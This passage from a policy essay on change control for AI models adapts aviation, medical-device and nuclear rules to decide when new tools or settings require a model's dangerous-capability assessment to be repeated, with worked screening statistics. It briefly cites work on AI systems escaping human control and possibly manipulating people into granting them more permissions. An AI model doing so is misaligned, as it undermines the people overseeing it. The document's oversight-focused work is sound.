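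A device has to work to pass its test, so faulty test equipment will probably make it fail and keep it off the market. But when a test is meant to show that an AI model can't do something, a broken tool can help the model pass. A change control plan for AI would therefore need a check that the tools worked during the test, as well as a pass mark.

### Aircraft that change a little at a time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design, but manufacturers often change an old design gradually instead of starting a new one. In 2000, the FAA responded with *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, a rule that requires significant design changes to meet the latest safety standards as far as practicable. For other changes, a manufacturer may be able to meet an older version of the standards.

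Under the rule, the FAA automatically treats a change as significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if "the assumptions used for certification" are no longer valid. The last test is a broken-condition trigger. If a developer certified its model on the assumption that the model could not control laboratory equipment, connecting it to a laboratory robot would be significant under a similar rule, even if the software change was small.

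Deciding what counts as an assumption is difficult even in aviation. In a July 2026 addendum (FAA, 2026), a committee recommended that the FAA define the term clearly in its guidance. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by listing its assumptions when it makes the safety case, while the people who relied on them still remember them.

The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the applicant has to evaluate the change and its effect on the product. The rule does not require the FAA to certify the whole aircraft again. AI evaluators could limit their work in the same way, but if they reassess the model, they should follow the aviation practice of using current standards. A quick comparison has to use the same method for both configurations, while a full reassessment should use the best elicitation methods available at the time, including any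 that were unknown when the model was released.

An aircraft's configuration is much easier to inspect than a model's. A new engine is obviously a large change, whereas two settings that look trivial raised Astra's score by at least 36 points. The size of a software change is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effect on a model. The FAA also decides for itself whether a change to an aircraft is significant, while under the EU code the developer makes that decision first.

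### Comparing a configuration with one already assessed

A developer can save work by asking whether a new configuration is more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, describes a similar method for new models in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), called a relative capability assessment. It can support releasing a model that is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. It can also support releasing a model that is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, if the new model will have similar safeguards.

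If this comparison does not settle the matter, evaluators can run a bottleneck assessment. They choose an ability that experts think would remove an obstacle to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, and test whether the model has it. A more thorough option is a threat simulation, in which people attempt a substantial part of a harmful project in a safe form, with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model helps. These studies take longer than automated tests but give better evidence about real use.

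The same methods could compare two configurations of one model, but the tests would have to change. For relative assessments, the Frontier Model Forum favours tests of foundational abilities such as mathematics and scientific understanding, because models that do well on them tend to do well in specialised fields too. That pattern can fail when a model gains a new tool. A program for designing DNA, for example, might greatly improve a model's results in one area of biology without changing its mathematics score. The Forum acknowledges a similar problem with models that perform alike on general tests but differ in a narrow field.

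A quick test for a new tool should therefore look more like a small bottleneck assessment. If the model failed the original tests because it could not choose which parts of a protein to change, the quick test should include many tasks that involve that choice. Evaluators also have to separate refusals from failures and remove answers that have leaked online, as the Forum recommends for comparisons between models.

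Even a careful comparison is reliable only if the original assessment was accurate. If the original evaluators missed half of what the model could do, a new configuration that scores no higher may be as dangerous as the old one actually was, not as safe as the assessment suggested.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a safety case sets a threshold of 20% on a set of dangerous tasks, after allowing for some improvement in elicitation. The model completed 6% of these tasks in the full assessment. The developer also keeps a screen, a quick test of 100 comparable tasks, and runs it without safeguards on each new configuration that might matter. The original configuration also scores 6% on the screen.

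The developer decides to reassess the model fully if the 95% interval around the new score includes the threshold. The interval is a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. With only 100 tasks, it is wide:

| Configuration | Score | 95% interval | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | About 3 to 12% | Keeps it as the baseline |
| With a longer context window | 9% | About 5 to 16% | Records the result |
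| With a new scientific tool | 17% | About 11 to 26% | Reassesses the model fully |

The longer context window needs only a record, because even the top of its interval is below 20%. The record should include the score, the interval and the exact configuration. It should not include a conclusion about whether the longer window helped, because a three-point difference could easily be chance.

The model also scored below the threshold with the scientific tool, so a developer who looked only at the score might approve the tool. But the model's true success rate with it could be 20% or more. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, a score of 17% would have an interval of about 15 to 19.5%, which just excludes the threshold.

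Evaluators would still have good reason to reassess the model. A rise from 6% to 17% suggests that the tool has fixed a weak step. The original evaluators looked for the best prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning for a model without this tool, and another combination might now work much better. The allowance they made for improvement may therefore be too small.

Under this rule, 13 successes out of 100 are enough to trigger a full reassessment. If a change leaves the true success rate at 6%, the screen will give a false alarm less than 1% of the time; at 9%, it will do so about 11% of the time. If a tool raises the true rate to exactly 20%, the screen will miss it about 2.5% of the time. These calculations assume that the tasks are independent and represent the dangerous work well.

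The rule works less well when the margin is narrow. With a true success rate of 12%, a change that had no effect would trigger a reassessment more than 40% of the time. A developer whose model is close to the threshold might do better to skip the screen and go straight to a thorough test.

### Why small changes need the original baseline

Now suppose that the developer uses a different rule, and reassesses the model only if a new version scores at least five points above the last one. Over a year it makes five changes:

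| Version | Score | Gain over the last version | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | – | – |
| Longer context window | 9% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Better search | 13% | 4 points | 7 points |
| Persistent memory | 16% | 3 points | 10 points |
| New scaffold | 19% | 3 points | 13 points |
| Tool for reading diagrams | 22% | 3 points | 16 points |

Every version passes, but the last one is above the 20% threshold. If the developer had compared each version with the original, the better search would have triggered a reassessment at 13%.

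The developer should compare each new configuration with the last one that had a full assessment. If it reassesses the model at 13% and finds the risk acceptable, that score can become the new baseline. The threshold must stay at 20%, though, so the margin shrinks from 14 points to seven. The developer also has to keep the old prompts, scaffold and settings working so that it can rerun the original configuration when the screen changes.

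Regulators in the other industries have had the same problem. The FAA needed its rule because small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft. Under that rule, it considers each change in the context of "all previous relevant design changes". The FDA has a stricter safeguard for certain devices. A manufacturer can sometimes get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under that plan.

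Nuclear operators, by contrast, compare each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes. In 1999, NRC staff proposed treating an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it took up no more than 10% of the remaining gap between the current level and the regulatory limit, subject to a further cap. In a letter published by the NRC, advisers who commented on the draft found the justification for 10% inadequate and asked how to manage incremental changes.

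Under the staff's formula, the share of the original margin left after *n* changes is at least:

> 0.9ⁿ

After ten changes, about 35% of the original margin would remain. The plant could get closer to the limit but never cross it through such changes alone. An AI test could not measure such small steps. In the example, 10% of the 14-point margin is 1.4 points, and evaluators would need about 5,000 attempts with each configuration to reliably detect a rise from 6% to 7.4%. A comparison with the original baseline is less precise but needs far fewer attempts, because once several small gains have added up, 100 tasks may be enough to show them.

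### Withholding an affordance until someone has tested it

A developer can also keep a new tool switched off until the tests are complete. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) provide much of the reasoning for this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which covers how to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. They think researchers do not yet understand well enough how a system's abilities and tendencies contribute to that danger, so they concentrate on what people can limit from outside the system.

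These include affordances and permissions. Stix and colleagues call an email account an affordance and the authorisation to send messages from it a permission. They recommend first asking whether the task requires the affordance at all. If it does, the people deploying the system should consider every action it would make possible and restrict permissions to the minimum the task needs, a principle known in computer security as least privilege.

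A developer could extend this advice into a rule that an untested affordance stays off by default. The old assessment then still describes the product, and nobody has to argue under time pressure about whether it also covers the new tool. In the meantime, the developer can release part of the affordance. It might let a model read a laboratory's files but not operate its equipment, or give the full tool to a small group of vetted customers first. OpenAI used a similar partial restriction when it launched ChatGPT agent with a restricted terminal.

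The approach works only where the developer has control. A developer can delay releasing its own browser and block some tools that customers try to connect through its API, but it can't stop people from connecting tools to downloaded weights. The developer also has to be right that the affordance is off. Anthropic was wrong about this when its supposedly isolated test machines turned out to have internet access.

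Least privilege also protects better against accidents and misbehaving agents than against malicious users, because someone who wants to cause harm will grant the model every permission they can. Stix and colleagues add that advanced systems might one day manipulate people into giving them more affordances and permissions, which would undermine the method even with well-meaning users.

Testing also has a commercial cost, because customers go without a useful tool while the tests run and may switch to a competitor that tests less. A developer can bear this cost more easily for a tool with an obvious connection to a serious risk, such as a protein design program, than for a hundred ordinary connectors.

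### Do tools change too often for any of this?

A sceptic might object that no company can reassess a model every time somebody publishes a tool. With full assessments alone, that is certainly true. The usual reply is to test in tiers, so that most changes get very little attention and a few get a great deal. In this invented example, a developer learns of 1,000 changes in a year:

| Tier | Which changes | Number | Staff days for each | Total staff days |
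|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Another tool for an action and subject already assessed | 900 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Screen | A new action, a new specialist subject or a broken condition | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Full reassessment | Any screened change whose interval includes the threshold | 10 of the 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The total is about 1,100 staff days, or roughly five people working full time for a year. Assessing all 1,000 changes fully would take 100,000 staff days. Nearly all of the 1,100 days go to the ten full reassessments, so it matters a great deal how many of those are false alarms. If the true success rate for every screened change were 9%, about 11 of the 100 would trigger an unnecessary reassessment by chance.

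With a larger screen of 200 tasks, the same rule would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time if the true rate is 9%. The extra tasks might add 100 staff days of work a year and save about 1,000. But good tasks are scarce in the most dangerous fields. SecureBio's test of literature research, for example, had only ten questions. If a developer runs the same 100 tasks dozens of times, its engineers may also start to adjust their scaffolds to those tasks, which would make the screen a worse guide to performance on other tasks.

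Time is another constraint. Automated tests can finish quickly, but a study with human participants may take months, and the product may gain several new tools before the study ends. The developer can freeze the configuration during the study or accept that the result will describe an older version. Freezing is safer but more expensive, for the same commercial reasons as withholding a tool.

The 900 changes in the lowest tier are harder to deal with, because nobody tests them. Someone, or more likely an automated classifier, assigns tools to this tier based on their names and descriptions. Suppose nine of the 900 are in the wrong tier. Screening a random 5% of the 900 would take another 45 staff days and give the developer only about a 37% chance of finding at least one of the nine. Screening a quarter of them would raise the chance to about 92%, but would take 225 staff days, more than twice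 as many as all the other screens together.
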